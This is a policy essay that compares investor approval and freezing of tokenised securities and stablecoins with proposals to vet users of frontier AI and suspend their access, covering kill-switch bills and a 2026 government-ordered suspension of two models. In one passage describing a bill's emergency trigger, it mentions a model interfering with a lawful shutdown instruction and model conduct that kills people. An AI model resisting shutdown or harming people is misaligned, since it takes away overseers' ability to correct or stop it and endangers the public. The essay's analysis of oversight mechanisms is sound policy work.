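# Approving and freezing holders of tokenised securities as a precedent for controlling access to AI systems

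## What is being compared

A tokenised security is a share, bond, fund unit or similar instrument whose ownership record is kept wholly or partly on a distributed ledger, a record that many computers keep synchronised. Issuers commonly build these instruments so that only approved parties can hold them and an administrator can stop a particular holder from transferring them. Governments and AI companies now face similar-looking decisions about who may rent large amounts of computing power, who may use the most capable AI models, and when someone should be able to cut off that access. Whether the financial practice is a useful precedent depends on details of both systems, so it helps to follow one example of each.

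### A tokenised bond

Suppose a company borrows $1 million by issuing 1,000 bonds of $1,000 each. Each bond is a promise to pay interest and return the money on a set date, and it is a security because investors can trade it. The company publishes a smart contract, which is a program stored on a digital ledger that runs when someone sends it an instruction. The program keeps a table of how many bonds each holder has, listed by wallet rather than by name, and each unit in the table is a token. A wallet is a ledger address controlled by a secret key, and anyone who has the key can move the tokens held there.

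A pension fund wants to buy 100 of the bonds. A broker first runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who the fund is, who owns it and what risk it poses as a customer. The broker acts as a gatekeeper, a firm that checks applicants and admits or refuses them. It approves the fund and adds the fund's wallet to the allowlist, the list of wallets that may receive the token. The fund pays $100,000 and the company sends it 100 tokens.

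Two years later the fund sells 40 bonds to an insurer. The fund signs an instruction with its secret key, and the smart contract checks that the fund's wallet holds at least 40 tokens and that the insurer's wallet is on the allowlist. If both conditions hold, the contract updates the table. If the insurer never went through KYC, the transfer fails regardless of what the two parties agreed.

| Moment | Company's wallet | Pension fund's wallet | Insurer's wallet |
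|---|---|---|---|
| After issue | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first sale | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| After the second sale | 900 | 60 | 40 |

ERC-3643 is an open-source standard for tokens on the Ethereum ledger. In outline, according to Hivemind Capital's *AML and KYC in Tokenized Securities*, its code checks the conditions for a transfer when the transfer is made, whereas an ordinary Ethereum token can go to any address. Ethereum itself is permissionless, meaning anyone may use it (a permissioned ledger restricts access). Because the restriction is in the token, a tightly controlled bond can be held and traded on a completely open network.

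Whether the table settles who owns the bond depends on the design. The *Statement on Tokenized Securities* (2026), by staff of the SEC, the main US securities regulator, distinguishes several designs. In one, the ledger forms part of the issuer's official register of holders, so moving the token moves the bond, and the issuer keeps a separate file that links each wallet to a name and address. In another, the official register stays off the ledger, and a token transfer only notifies the issuer to update it. Third parties with no connection to the issuer also create tokens. Some of these represent a claim on a security that a custodian holds. Others only track the security's price, and freezing one of them does nothing to the security itself. *SoK of RWA Tokenization* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the general arrangement as a "dual-state system", with a legal record and a computational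 record that someone has to keep in agreement.

The administrator of a smart contract can often freeze holders and force transfers, as well as maintain the allowlist. A freeze stops a holder from moving an asset, but the holder still owns it. A forced transfer moves the token without the holder's consent. Both differ from a trading halt, which stops trading in one security for everyone.

Tokenised securities are fairly new. *Tokenization of Financial Assets* (2025), a report by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, found that tokenisation remained a small part of finance and that market participants still seemed to prefer conventional systems for settling trades when they had the choice. In March 2026, Bentsen (2026) testified about tokenised real-world assets to the US House of Representatives on behalf of securities firms, and put their worldwide value at more than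 $26 billion, up 280% in a year. More than $11 billion of that was US Treasury debt.

The legal duties behind the code are much older, and tokenisation mostly does not change them. SEC staff hold that the format of a security does not affect how federal securities law applies to it. Securities Commission Malaysia's *Frequently Asked Questions on Tokenised Capital Market Products* likewise state that anyone offering tokenised bonds there must follow the existing guidelines for bonds. The precedent therefore has two parts: long-standing rules about who may sell what to whom, and a recent technique for enforcing some of them automatically. An argument that AI policy should copy tokenised securities could be about either part, and evidence that one works is little evidence that the other does.

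### Hosted and open-weight models

Compute and weights both matter on the AI side. Compute is the processing power that trains or runs a model, and users often rent it from a cloud company. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights matter so much for control because anyone who has them and enough compute can run their own copy of the model.

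A hosted model runs on machines chosen by its developer or a cloud company. When an analyst asks one to find flaws in a piece of software, the analyst's program sends the question over the internet with a key that identifies the account. The provider's system checks the key and the account's usage limits, and may screen the question for dangerous content. A machine holding the weights then computes an answer, which the provider may also screen before sending it back. The provider usually logs the exchange. The weights never leave the provider's servers, so the analyst receives only the answers, and the provider can withdraw the analyst's permission to use the model before the next question.

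Now suppose the analyst instead uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The analyst downloads the file once, loads it onto a powerful enough computer in the office, and asks the same question. No request leaves the building and no provider checks an account, so the developer cannot tell that the question was asked. If the developer later removes the file from its website, the analyst's copy still works.

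An intermediate case is an analyst who lacks a powerful enough machine and rents one from a cloud company to run the open-weight model or train a new model. The cloud company knows its customer and can end the rental, but it doesn't control the model file. Checking who rents compute and checking who uses a model are therefore separate jobs, often done by separate firms.

The pension fund's position differs somewhat from each of these. Like the analyst with the downloaded file, the fund holds something of value, but it can transfer the bond only by changing a shared record, and the smart contract controls that change. The analyst can pass on the file by copying it, with no shared record to change. Access to a hosted model is closer to the bond in one respect, because a system can block each use, but the analyst has a service rather than property.

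### The two claims

The proposal under test combines two claims that can stand or fall separately.

The first is that **parties should be approved before they get frontier models or compute**, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day or the computing power needed to build them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contains a strong version for compute, in which only verified and approved users could get enough to train frontier systems, and cloud providers would have to refuse unverified customers above a set threshold.

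The second is that **an authority should be able to suspend access on suspicion**. Suspension here means stopping an AI service for one user, one function, one model or everyone, with the possibility of restoring it. Whether suspicion should be enough is contentious, and proposals differ on it. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to suspend an account that they or the government identify as posing a risk. Its emergency power is narrower and requires more than suspicion. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that a serious incident had occurred, such as unintended conduct by a model that killed at least ten people, or a model's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down.

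Someone could reasonably accept the claim about approval and reject the one about suspension, or the reverse. Approval applies to every applicant before they have done anything, and its main drawbacks are delay, lost privacy and the wrongful exclusion of harmless people. Suspension affects a few holders or users, but authorities often impose it in a hurry and on incomplete evidence, and it can interrupt work that others depend on. A record of successful investor checks would support the claim about approval, but it would not show whether authorities freeze the right accounts in time.

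As of December 2026, no published work appears to compare control over holders of tokenised securities with control over access to AI. The nearest proposals borrow from banks' customer checks, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* does explicitly. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, compares them with three existing monitoring regimes (for financial transactions, drug safety and aviation safety) and judges the anti-money-laundering system structurally the closest. That system relies on regulated intermediaries to check customers and report suspicious activity, and it has grown over thirty years across more than 200 jurisdictions. *Beyond Training* also warns that the system copes with evasion only because countries built institutions to coordinate, and that none of the three regimes corresponds exactly to AI.

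Two other works apply related financial controls to AI agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) adapts customer checks to agents that spend money, under the name "Know Your Agent", and covers who can pause an agent or revoke its authority. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for groups of interacting agents, modelled on the automatic halts that exchanges use when prices move sharply. These would begin with limits on particular agents and escalate to a pause on all non-essential activity.

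Tokenised securities add to the banking comparison because the check is built into the asset. A bank checks its customer, but the customer's cash can then circulate among people the bank hasn't checked. With a permissioned token, every later buyer must pass the same check as the first. A comparable mechanism for AI, if one existed, would address the most obvious weakness of checking only the first customer, which is that an approved customer can pass access to others.

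### Product, gatekeeper, user, system

Discussions of AI regulation through financial analogies tend to run together four different acts.

*Approving a product* applies to the thing being offered. US law requires every offer and sale of a security to be registered unless an exemption applies, but registration is mainly for disclosure and does not certify that the security is a good investment. The AI counterpart would be a safety test that a model must pass before release.

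*Licensing a gatekeeper* applies to the firm in the middle, such as the pension fund's broker. A licensed broker can still sell a bad bond or admit a customer it should have refused.

*Approving a user* concerns the person or organisation seeking access. The first claim is about this act, and the allowlist records it.

*Halting a system* stops it for everyone who uses it. A trading halt stops trading in a security, and switching off a hosted model stops an AI service.

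The most prominent securities analogy in AI policy is about the first two. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Frontier developers would have to join, and their models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. Google and the head of its DeepMind laboratory have called for something similar. But a FINRA for AI could operate for years without requiring any individual user to be approved, so its merits are mostly irrelevant here. The proposal is relevant to the second claim only because Thomas would leave major violations to the supervising agency, which could suspend a model after release.

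A restriction on some users of an AI system has already become a halt for everyone. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that complying meant disabling both models for all customers. According to Rozenshtein, this was because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as the order required.

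That episode also links the two claims more closely than logic requires. The better a provider knows its users, the more narrowly it can suspend them. Even a supporter of civil liberties who dislikes identity checks might have to admit that their absence made this suspension far broader than its stated target. It doesn't follow that every AI company should record its customers' nationality, which would be a heavy burden to impose just to make one kind of order easier to carry out.

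### Four questions for each mechanism

Parts of the financial practice may carry over even if the whole does not. Four questions help to sort them.

For a tokenised bond, the broker can decline the customer and the smart contract can block the transfer. For a hosted AI model, the developer or the cloud company can refuse access. Often one party has the technical means to refuse and another has the legal authority to order a refusal. This gap is a central theme of *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous technologies. Perez finds that no US law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation.

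Some investor rules protect would-be buyers from losses they may not understand, and these checks can rely fairly heavily on the applicant's own answers. Anti-money-laundering checks protect everyone else, so they have to work even when applicants lie. Restrictions on frontier AI are overwhelmingly of the second kind, since the worry is what a user might do to others with a capable model. Checks that rely on applicants' honesty therefore carry over less well to AI.

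A smart contract can enforce an allowlist because every transfer of the token has to pass through it. A hosted model has a similar chokepoint, but a downloaded model does not. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that no US authority can recall Chinese open-weight models. For hosted models, *Beyond Training* found account checks at all four providers it examined. These checks identify the caller but fall short of the full KYC that financial regulators demand.

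Both a mistaken freeze and a mistaken approval can be harder to undo for an AI system than for a token. If an administrator freezes a holder by mistake, lifting the freeze leaves the holder with the same number of tokens, although their price may have fallen in the meantime. Anthropic restored access to its models in stages and had Fable 5 back worldwide by 1 July, but customers could not recover the weeks they had lost. If the mistake was to approve someone, a forced transfer may retrieve a token from the wrong wallet, but an answer that a model has already given cannot be retrieved. Lawmakers have paid little attention to reversal so far. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

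## How buyers are approved before they can hold a tokenised security

Financial regulators usually license the firms that deal with investors and write rules about whom those firms may accept. They rarely approve individual investors themselves. In the pension fund example, the broker approved the buyer, and the regulator would probably never have heard of the sale.

### Who approves whom

The *Circular on intermediaries engaging in tokenised securities-related activities* (2023), issued by Hong Kong's securities regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), treats a tokenised bond as an ordinary bond with a "tokenisation wrapper", so the existing rules on selling bonds apply. Brokers and fund managers must examine both the security and the technology, tell clients about any limits on transfers, and discuss their plans with the SFC in advance. The circular includes no step in which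 the SFC itself approves a client.

In 2019 the SFC limited security tokens to professional investors, but in 2023 it decided that tokenised versions of traditional securities did not need that blanket restriction. If an offer has not gone through Hong Kong's public-offering process, the seller must still sell only to professional investors or use another exemption. An individual generally counts as a professional investor if their portfolio is worth at least HK$8 million.

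In Hong Kong, brokers have a legal duty to check buyers, but the circular leaves an allowlist inside the token optional, as an extra precaution. The SFC warns that tokens anyone can transfer carry higher risks of theft and money laundering, and it mentions allowlisting as one control that can reduce the risk of loss. A trading platform can cite such a control when it asks the SFC to exempt certain tokens from its compensation scheme.

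British regulators also approve the intermediary, which then admits its own users. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority opened the Digital Securities Sandbox in 2024 so that firms could run ledger-based depositories and trading venues under modified rules. A depository keeps the central record of who holds a security. A firm must satisfy the regulators before it goes live, and they limit the value of its business until it shows that it can handle more. The SEC took a similar approach in June 2026, when it gave Paxos Securities Settlement Company temporary permission to run a ledger-based depository. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, Paxos serves participants that meet the company's own membership, compliance and risk-management requirements.

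A few regulators have approved investors one at a time, under older rules unrelated to tokenisation. A foreign institution needs a licence from the China Securities Regulatory Commission to buy mainland Chinese shares through the country's qualified-investor programme. South Korea made foreign investors register with its financial supervisor from 1992 until December 2023, when it dropped the requirement to make its market easier to enter. India's regulator handed the registration of foreign portfolio investors to custodian banks and similar firms in 2014.

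Large stakes in banks are a more durable exception. Anyone acquiring 10% or more of a British bank needs the regulator's approval first, because a bad owner could endanger depositors. This seems a better model for frontier AI than ordinary investor checks, because there are few applicants, each could do serious harm to other people, and a regulator has time to spend weeks on each one. It would be a poor model for approving millions of chatbot users.

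At the other extreme, a regulator can set criteria and let private parties apply them without needing a licence to do so. In American private offerings, for example, a company that sells its own bonds can check the buyers itself.

### The accredited-investor test

Rule 506 of the SEC's Regulation D, a common exemption from the US duty to register an offer, depends mostly on selling to "accredited investors". An individual qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home, or with an income above $200,000 ($300,000 together with a spouse or partner) in each of the past two years and a reasonable expectation of the same this year. Since 2020, people with certain professional securities licences have also qualified, whatever their wealth. Banks, insurers and brokers qualify automatically, while most other organisations need more than $5 million in assets.

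How thoroughly a company must check that its buyers are accredited depends on whether it advertises the offer. If it doesn't advertise, it needs only a reasonable belief that a buyer is accredited, and a questionnaire completed by the buyer is often enough. If it advertises, every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this, for example by looking at tax returns or getting a letter from the buyer's accountant. In 2025 SEC staff accepted a simpler method for advertised offers. An individual who invests at least $200,000, and states in writing that they are accredited and that nobody else financed the purchase, can normally pass without handing over financial records.

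The accredited-investor test exists to protect the buyer. The US Supreme Court held in 1953 that the exemption for private offerings was for investors who could "fend for themselves" without the disclosures that come with registration. Wealth is a rough proxy for that ability. Someone who inherited $2 million and has never read a balance sheet passes, while a finance lecturer who earns $90,000 and has modest savings and no securities licence fails.

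The accredited-investor test doesn't measure whether a buyer is dangerous to others, so a rich fraudster can pass it. A similar rule for frontier AI models would admit wealthy users with bad intentions and exclude harmless users who lacked money. Know-your-customer and sanctions checks do protect third parties, and they apply regardless of wealth.

The effect of a fixed threshold can also change over time. The SEC set the $200,000 and $1 million figures in 1982 and did not tie them to inflation. Its staff estimated in 2023 that the share of American households that qualified had grown from about 2% in 1983 to more than 18% in 2022. This happened without anyone deciding that more households could fend for themselves. AI rules triggered by a fixed amount of compute could likewise come to cover more systems as hardware gets cheaper.

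The code can also keep enforcing a legal restriction after it has ended. Ordinary holders of privately sold securities can generally resell them to the public after six months or a year, depending on whether the company files regular reports with the SEC. A token that only accredited investors can buy would then be stricter than the law, unless the issuer changed its settings.

### How the token applies the decision

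Lebrun, Malghem and colleagues (2021) proposed ERC-3643, the Ethereum standard for permissioned tokens. It was finalised in 2023, according to its website, *The open standard for permissioned tokens*. The specification, *ERC-3643*, splits approval among several small programs on the ledger. The process has five steps.

1. The issuer decides which claims a holder needs and whose signatures it will accept. A claim is a signed statement about an investor, such as that it has passed KYC or is accredited.
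2. A firm that the issuer trusts checks the investor and signs the claim. The claim sits in the investor's identity contract, a program on the ledger that represents the investor.
3. An agent appointed by the issuer enters the investor's wallet in the identity registry, which links the wallet to the identity contract and to a country code.
4. When someone sends tokens, the token contract uses the registry to check that the receiver's wallet is listed and has the right claims from the right signers. It then consults a separate compliance contract, which holds rules for the offering as a whole, such as a cap on each investor's holding or a maximum number of holders per country.
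5. If any check fails, the ledger cancels the whole transfer and every balance stays as it was.

The pension fund from the earlier example has 60 bonds left. Suppose the issuer requires KYC and accredited-investor claims signed by a firm called Alder, caps each investor at 100 bonds, and accepts holders only in the United States and Britain. The fund sends 25 bonds to an American university endowment that Alder has checked. It then tries to send 25 more to a London trading firm whose claims are signed by Birch, which isn't on the issuer's list.

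| Check, in order | 25 bonds to the endowment | 25 bonds to the trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Token is not paused | Pass | Pass |
| Neither wallet is frozen | Pass | Pass |
| Sender has enough free tokens | Pass: 60 available | Pass: 35 available |
| Receiver has the required claims | Pass: Alder signed them | Fail: only Birch signed them |
| Offering's rules allow the transfer | Pass: 25 is under the cap | Not reached |
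| Fund's balance afterwards | 35 | 35 |

The London firm may be respectable. The contract rejected it because of whose signature it had, and the firm can fix that by going to Alder. But if it had already paid for the bonds by bank transfer, the ledger would not return the money. The standard therefore requires a way for the parties to test a transfer before they send it.

No public authority has a built-in role in this process. The issuer chooses the trusted signers and appoints the agents who maintain the registry, and it can appoint itself as an agent. A regulator can require particular rules, but the issuer puts them into the code. *ERC-1450*, an alternative Ethereum standard, concentrates control further by giving a single transfer agent (a firm that keeps a company's register of shareholders) exclusive power to transfer, create and destroy tokens. That agent also performs the KYC checks.

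ERC-3643 lets several tokens share one list of investors, so an investor that has passed KYC for one bond may not need to repeat it for the next. Each token still keeps its own list of required claims and accepted signers. AI companies could borrow this design fairly directly to avoid checking the same customers repeatedly. They would also inherit its weakness, because one careless signer can let the same bad customer into every service that accepts that signer's claims.

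A second weakness is that the contract checks only the wallet, not the person who controls it. If the endowment gave its secret key to an unapproved buyer, the buyer could control the bonds without any transfer for the contract to check. Shared passwords cause the same problem for any online service.

### When approval lapses

A holder that loses approval under ERC-3643 can't buy more tokens but keeps the ones it has. The Ethereum specification applies the identity check only to the receiver of a transfer. The sender needs enough free tokens and an unfrozen wallet, but doesn't need valid claims. If the endowment's KYC claim becomes invalid next year, it can't receive any more bonds, but it can keep its 25 or sell them to any approved buyer. To stop the sale, an agent would have to take the separate step of freezing the wallet or the tokens.

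An issuer could write a stricter rule that also checks the sender, because the compliance contract receives both addresses. But the default makes sense when the aim is to protect investors, since someone who no longer qualifies to hold a risky bond should be able to get rid of it.

This default would be wrong for AI. A developer that withdraws a customer's approval because it suspects them of planning an attack wants to stop them using the model. If the model is hosted, the provider can do this easily by refusing the customer's next question. This gives the developer stronger control over approved users than ERC-3643 gives an issuer by default.

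Issuers can also withdraw approval in bulk. If our bond issuer removed Alder from its list of trusted signers, every investor that relied on Alder's claims would fail the check the next time it tried to buy. This lets the issuer respond quickly when a gatekeeper turns out to be corrupt or careless, but it also shuts out the gatekeeper's honest customers until someone else checks them.

### The Depository Trust Company's service

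The most important American test of these controls is at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds more than $100 trillion of securities for the banks and brokers it calls participants. In December 2025, DTC asked SEC staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement action if it let participants record some holdings as tokens. The SEC's *No-Action Letter Request Related to The Depository Trust Company’s Development* (2025) contains the request and the staff's agreement. The agreement covers only enforcement, settles no legal question, and lapses three years after launch.

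A participant first registers a wallet with DTC, which screens it against US sanctions. The participant might then ask DTC to convert 500 shares of a large company. DTC moves the shares into a pooled account, where they stay locked, and creates 500 tokens in the participant's wallet. The participant can then send the tokens to any other registered wallet, at any hour, without asking DTC. The token's code must block transfers to any unregistered wallet. DTC named ERC-3643 as one standard that meets its requirements.

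Participants move tokens directly, but DTC still keeps a central record. Its software monitors the ledgers and logs each transfer, and that log is DTC's official record. The shares remain registered in the name of DTC's nominee throughout.

DTC approves its participants but not their clients. A broker can register a wallet for a client and even give the client the keys, but DTC recognises only the broker as the holder and holds it fully responsible for what happens in the wallet. A hedge fund could therefore control tokens from day to day without any relationship with DTC. A close parallel in AI is a cloud company that rents machines to a reseller, because how well the final user is checked then depends on the reseller.

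DTC also keeps an override, a "root wallet" that can convert, move, create or destroy any of the tokens without the holder's key. DTC says its reasons for using it include mistaken entries, lost or stolen tokens, malfeasance, and corporate events that require holders to exchange one security for another. It argues that the override protects participants much as an ordinary central record does. That is plausible, but holders then have to trust DTC about as much as they did before.

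SEC staff will receive a quarterly report that includes each use of the root wallet to reverse a problem. DTC has committed to publish its technical standards, approved ledgers and fees, but not these reversals. Outsiders may never find out how often DTC used the override or whether it used it well, which would make the pilot much less useful as a precedent for anyone else.

The pilot is deliberately small. It covers shares in the Russell 1000 index of large US companies, US government debt, and funds that track major indices. DTC gives the tokens no value when it calculates whether a participant has enough collateral, so a failure in the new system should not spread to the old one. DTC also excluded participants for which it has certain tax or reporting duties, about 11% of the total in October 2025, until it works out how to meet those duties with tokens.

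On 15 July 2026 DTC's parent company converted real holdings into tokens and used them in trades with more than 30 firms (DTCC, 2026). PostTrade 360 reported that the conversions ran on both a private network and Canton, a public one. The full tokenisation service opened in late October with 19 firms signed up (Jakubowski, 2026). By 1 December major financial firms were starting to use it, and DTCC was already considering extensions (Basar, 2026). Five or six weeks of operation is too short to show whether the controls work under pressure.

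### The SEC's September 2026 order

On 17 September 2026 the SEC granted a five-year exemption that lets a new type of venue trade tokenised versions of exchange-listed shares without registering as an exchange. Qualifying venues use automated market makers, which are programs that hold a pool of two assets and set the price by a formula based on the amount of each in the pool.

Under the SEC's exemption, only participants who meet a venue's standards may trade there, but the venue's smart contracts must be public, open to audit, and on a public permissionless ledger, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026). The token must carry the same voting, dividend and liquidation rights as the ordinary share. The SEC also limits how many stocks a venue can offer and how much of each it can trade, with different limits for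 two tiers of stock, and forbids the venue from lending participants money to buy them.

The SEC lets each venue decide whom to admit. WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) explains that a venue must set standards for access to qualify, and that its users must be "verified or credentialed". A venue gives public notice before it opens, but this is a much weaker check than a licence. Three venues had filed notices by late October, and EconoTimes' *SEC Exemption Leaves Tokenized-Stock Ledger Eligibility Unsettled* (2026) notes that the SEC's list of them does not confirm that any of them meets the conditions for ledgers. This is close to a pure criteria regime, in which the regulator learns only afterwards whether the gatekeeper did its job well. I would not want to approve users of dangerous AI models this way.

 

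The order's halt condition is stricter. When the main listing exchange halts or suspends trading in the ordinary share, the venue must stop trading the tokenised one. The venue doesn't have to make a judgement, so the rule is easy to follow and check, and traders can't avoid a halt by switching to the token on that venue. A comparable AI rule might require every cloud company that hosts a model to stop serving it once the developer has suspended it for safety reasons.

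The industry had argued about such an exemption for months. SIFMA (2026), the trade association for US brokers, investment banks and asset managers, wanted the SEC to regulate automated market makers by function, whatever their technology. Galaxy Digital's *Automated Market Makers, Tokenized Securities, and Technology Neutrality* (2026) took the opposite side, arguing that programs in a defined class are not exchanges and that the firms supplying their pools are not dealers. The World Federation of Exchanges asked the SEC to keep any relief narrow and conditional, and to consider a time limit or staged expansion.

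The SEC gave several reasons for the order. Exchange rules were written for markets where buyers and sellers post competing bids and offers, which a pool with a pricing formula doesn't have. WilmerHale reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, presented the order as an interim step after Congress failed to advance a bill on digital assets, the CLARITY Act. Commissioner Hester Peirce saw a limited opportunity to observe how the tokens trade. Commissioner Mark Uyeda pointed to money market funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds, all of which SEC exemptions had helped to develop.

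Critics also objected to the procedure. In *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026), SIFMA complained that the order took effect on publication, before anyone could comment on it, and warned that early design choices would shape the market well before permanent rules arrived. Uyeda's examples give some support to that worry, since all three products grew into very large markets. The five-year limit and trading caps reduce the risk, but firms could still build businesses in that time that a later SEC would find hard to close.

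The sharpest dispute is about whether companies must consent to having their shares tokenised. If an unaffiliated firm tokenises a company's stock, the company gets advance notice and a chance to object. SIFMA wants venues to need the company's active consent, a longer period for objections, and a way for companies to opt out of all venues at once. It accepts that these changes would require the SEC to amend the order. More than 20 companies have already filed objections to a tokenisation venture between the crypto exchange OKX and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, according to *The SEC’s innovation exemption is facing its first test* (Graham, 2026).

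## How holdings are frozen, and how often the freeze comes too late

An allowlist does not stop a holder who passed the check last year and comes under suspicion today. An administrator has to freeze that holder's asset, and the freeze must take effect before the holder moves it.

### From suspicion to a refused transfer

Suppose police suspect that someone bought our company's bonds with stolen money. They take a court order to the issuer, whose compliance staff work out which wallet it covers. An agent with the right key then marks that wallet as frozen in the smart contract. If the holder tries to sell, the contract cancels the transfer because the wallet is frozen.

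Only the last step is automatic. The earlier ones depend on people, who may be responding to different triggers. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) lists requests from courts, police and regulators; matches with sanctions lists; money flows linked to crime; and precautions during some technical migrations. It covers stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Their issuers have far more experience of freezing than issuers of tokenised securities do.

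Whether and when an issuer freezes tokens depends a lot on its own policy. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, reserves the right to freeze tokens whenever the law requires it or Tether thinks it prudent. Circle, which issues USDC, blocks an address only to comply with the law or to protect the network's security, according to *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a report by the cryptocurrency-tracing company AMLBot. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' funds to hide their origin. Circle froze the listed addresses within days. Forkast reported that Tether held off because it had no clear instruction from law enforcement and thought a freeze might interfere with investigations.

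Police in the United States normally need a judge's authorisation to seize property, but they can also ask the issuer to freeze a wallet without going to court. This practice is growing, according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US law on stablecoins, supports it by requiring issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens when law enforcement directs them to.

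### What an administrator can do to a holding

Administrators have several controls besides a full freeze. The table shows what each would do to an investor with 100 tokens.

| Control | Effect on the investor | Effect on other holders |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the wallet | Owns 100, can send none | None |
| Freeze 30 tokens | Owns 100, can send up to 70 | None |
| Pause the token | Owns 100, can send none | They can't send any either |
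| Force a transfer of 30 | Owns or controls 70 | One wallet receives 30 |
| Destroy 30 | Has 70 left | None, but the total supply falls |

In a partial freeze, the contract stores the investor's balance and the frozen amount, and allows transfers up to the difference. If an investor has 100 tokens and 30 are frozen, an attempt to send 80 fails entirely, and the contract doesn't send 70 instead. A transfer of 70 succeeds and leaves 30 tokens, all frozen. If 50 new tokens then arrive, the investor has 80 and can send 50. The contract doesn't mark particular tokens as frozen, which is fine for bonds because their units are interchangeable.

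A partial freeze suits a dispute over part of a holding. A pause stops every investor, so it suits a fault in the token itself and would be out of proportion as a way to catch one investor. Unlike a trading halt, such as the one in the SEC's September order, a pause blocks gifts and internal transfers as well as trades.

When Tether destroys stolen tokens it has frozen, it often creates the same number in a wallet belonging to the victim or the police. AMLBot describes a 2024 fraud case in which the FBI traced stolen bitcoin to wallets holding USDT and Tether returned the money this way. Circle doesn't offer this, so frozen USDC stays where it is until the legal basis for the freeze ends. TRM Labs, which sells tracing services to investigators, argues in its *Comment on FinCEN and OFAC's Proposed Rule Implementing the GENIUS Act* that destroying and reissuing tokens can compensate victims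 without the months or years of court process that a frozen bank account requires. Some of that time, however, is there so that the account holder can contest the claim.

### One command, several legal meanings

Bloomberg Government's *Stablecoin Oversight Poses Challenges as Digital Currency Grows* points out that a freeze can stop an asset moving but doesn't settle who controls it, for how long, or who ends up with it. A forced transfer doesn't settle these questions either. Suppose an administrator moves an investor's 100 tokens to a wallet run by the state. The state might have seized the tokens until a trial ends, or confiscated them, ending the investor's claim. It might be about to sell them to pay the investor's debts, or to return them to someone the investor stole them from. The ledger shows the same movement of 100 tokens in every case.

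Kim (2026), in *Mechanizing Typed Regulatory Actions for Security Tokens*, proposes making the administrator specify which of these is happening. Kim works at Oraclizer Labs and co-wrote the draft standard on which the paper builds. The proposal has six types of command: freeze, seize, confiscate, liquidate, restrict and recover. Each type requires its own evidence. The administrator can reverse a freeze, seizure or restriction by referring to the original action, which restores the state recorded before it. Confiscation, liquidation and recovery have no built-in reversal.

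Freeze orders can overlap. Suppose one authority has 30 of an investor's tokens frozen and a second authority raises the total to 50. If the second withdraws its order, the frozen amount should return to 30, but an administrator who pressed "unfreeze" might release all 50. Kim's model avoids this by tying each release to a particular order. It also rejects releases that arrive out of sequence, which seems awkward if the first authority lifts its freeze before the second.

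Kim also distinguishes between a contract rejecting a command because it failed the checks and rejecting it because the contract couldn't get the data it needed. The two refusals look the same from outside, but the command should be retried in the second case and usually not in the first.

No label can make the underlying order lawful. Kim proves this with a computer-checked theorem. If a contract receives the same data whether or not the recipient is the rightful owner, it will do the same thing in both cases. This is close to obvious, but it is a useful reply to anyone who treats a successful transaction as evidence of a valid claim. An AI company that disables an account has much the same problem. It might be responding to an unpaid bill or a suspected attack, and unless someone records which, nobody can tell later what evidence the command needed or when the customer should get access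 back.

### Why stablecoin data are only a partial guide

The best measurements of freezing come from the stablecoins USDT and USDC, which are not securities and which anyone with a wallet can receive. *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that once such tokens move into wallets that people control themselves, conventional interventions no longer reach their transactions. Money and Banking's *A Modified Gresham’s Law of Stablecoins* compares stablecoins to bearer instruments, which belong to whoever holds them, and adds that US money-laundering rules for domestic institutions don't cover stablecoins that people hold and trade abroad.

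A suspect can send an allowlisted bond to far fewer recipients than a stablecoin. Every possible buyer has passed a check, so the issuer can find out who received the bond and freeze it there. An administrator with powers like those of the Depository Trust Company's root wallet could also take it back, although the new holder might be an innocent buyer who paid full price. Escape rates for stablecoins therefore probably overstate the problem for tokenised securities. Freezes work in much the same way for both on a public ledger, so the stablecoin evidence on technical delay applies better.

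The stablecoin may be the closer comparison for AI. Someone who loses an account with a hosted model can often open another with a new email address, much as a USDT holder can send tokens to a new wallet.

### Wallets that were already empty

For *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026), Wu, Bai and colleagues collected every freeze of USDT and USDC on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. They found 2,418 frozen USDT addresses and 341 frozen USDC addresses, which they then filtered in two stages.

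First they removed addresses that the issuer later unfroze, since many of those freezes were tests or mistakes, or followed problems that the holder had since fixed. For USDT they also removed cases where Tether was recovering tokens sent to the wrong place. This left 2,066 USDT and 239 USDC addresses. Only the first rule applied to USDC, so Circle appears to have lifted all 102 of the USDC freezes removed at this stage, or about 30% of its total.

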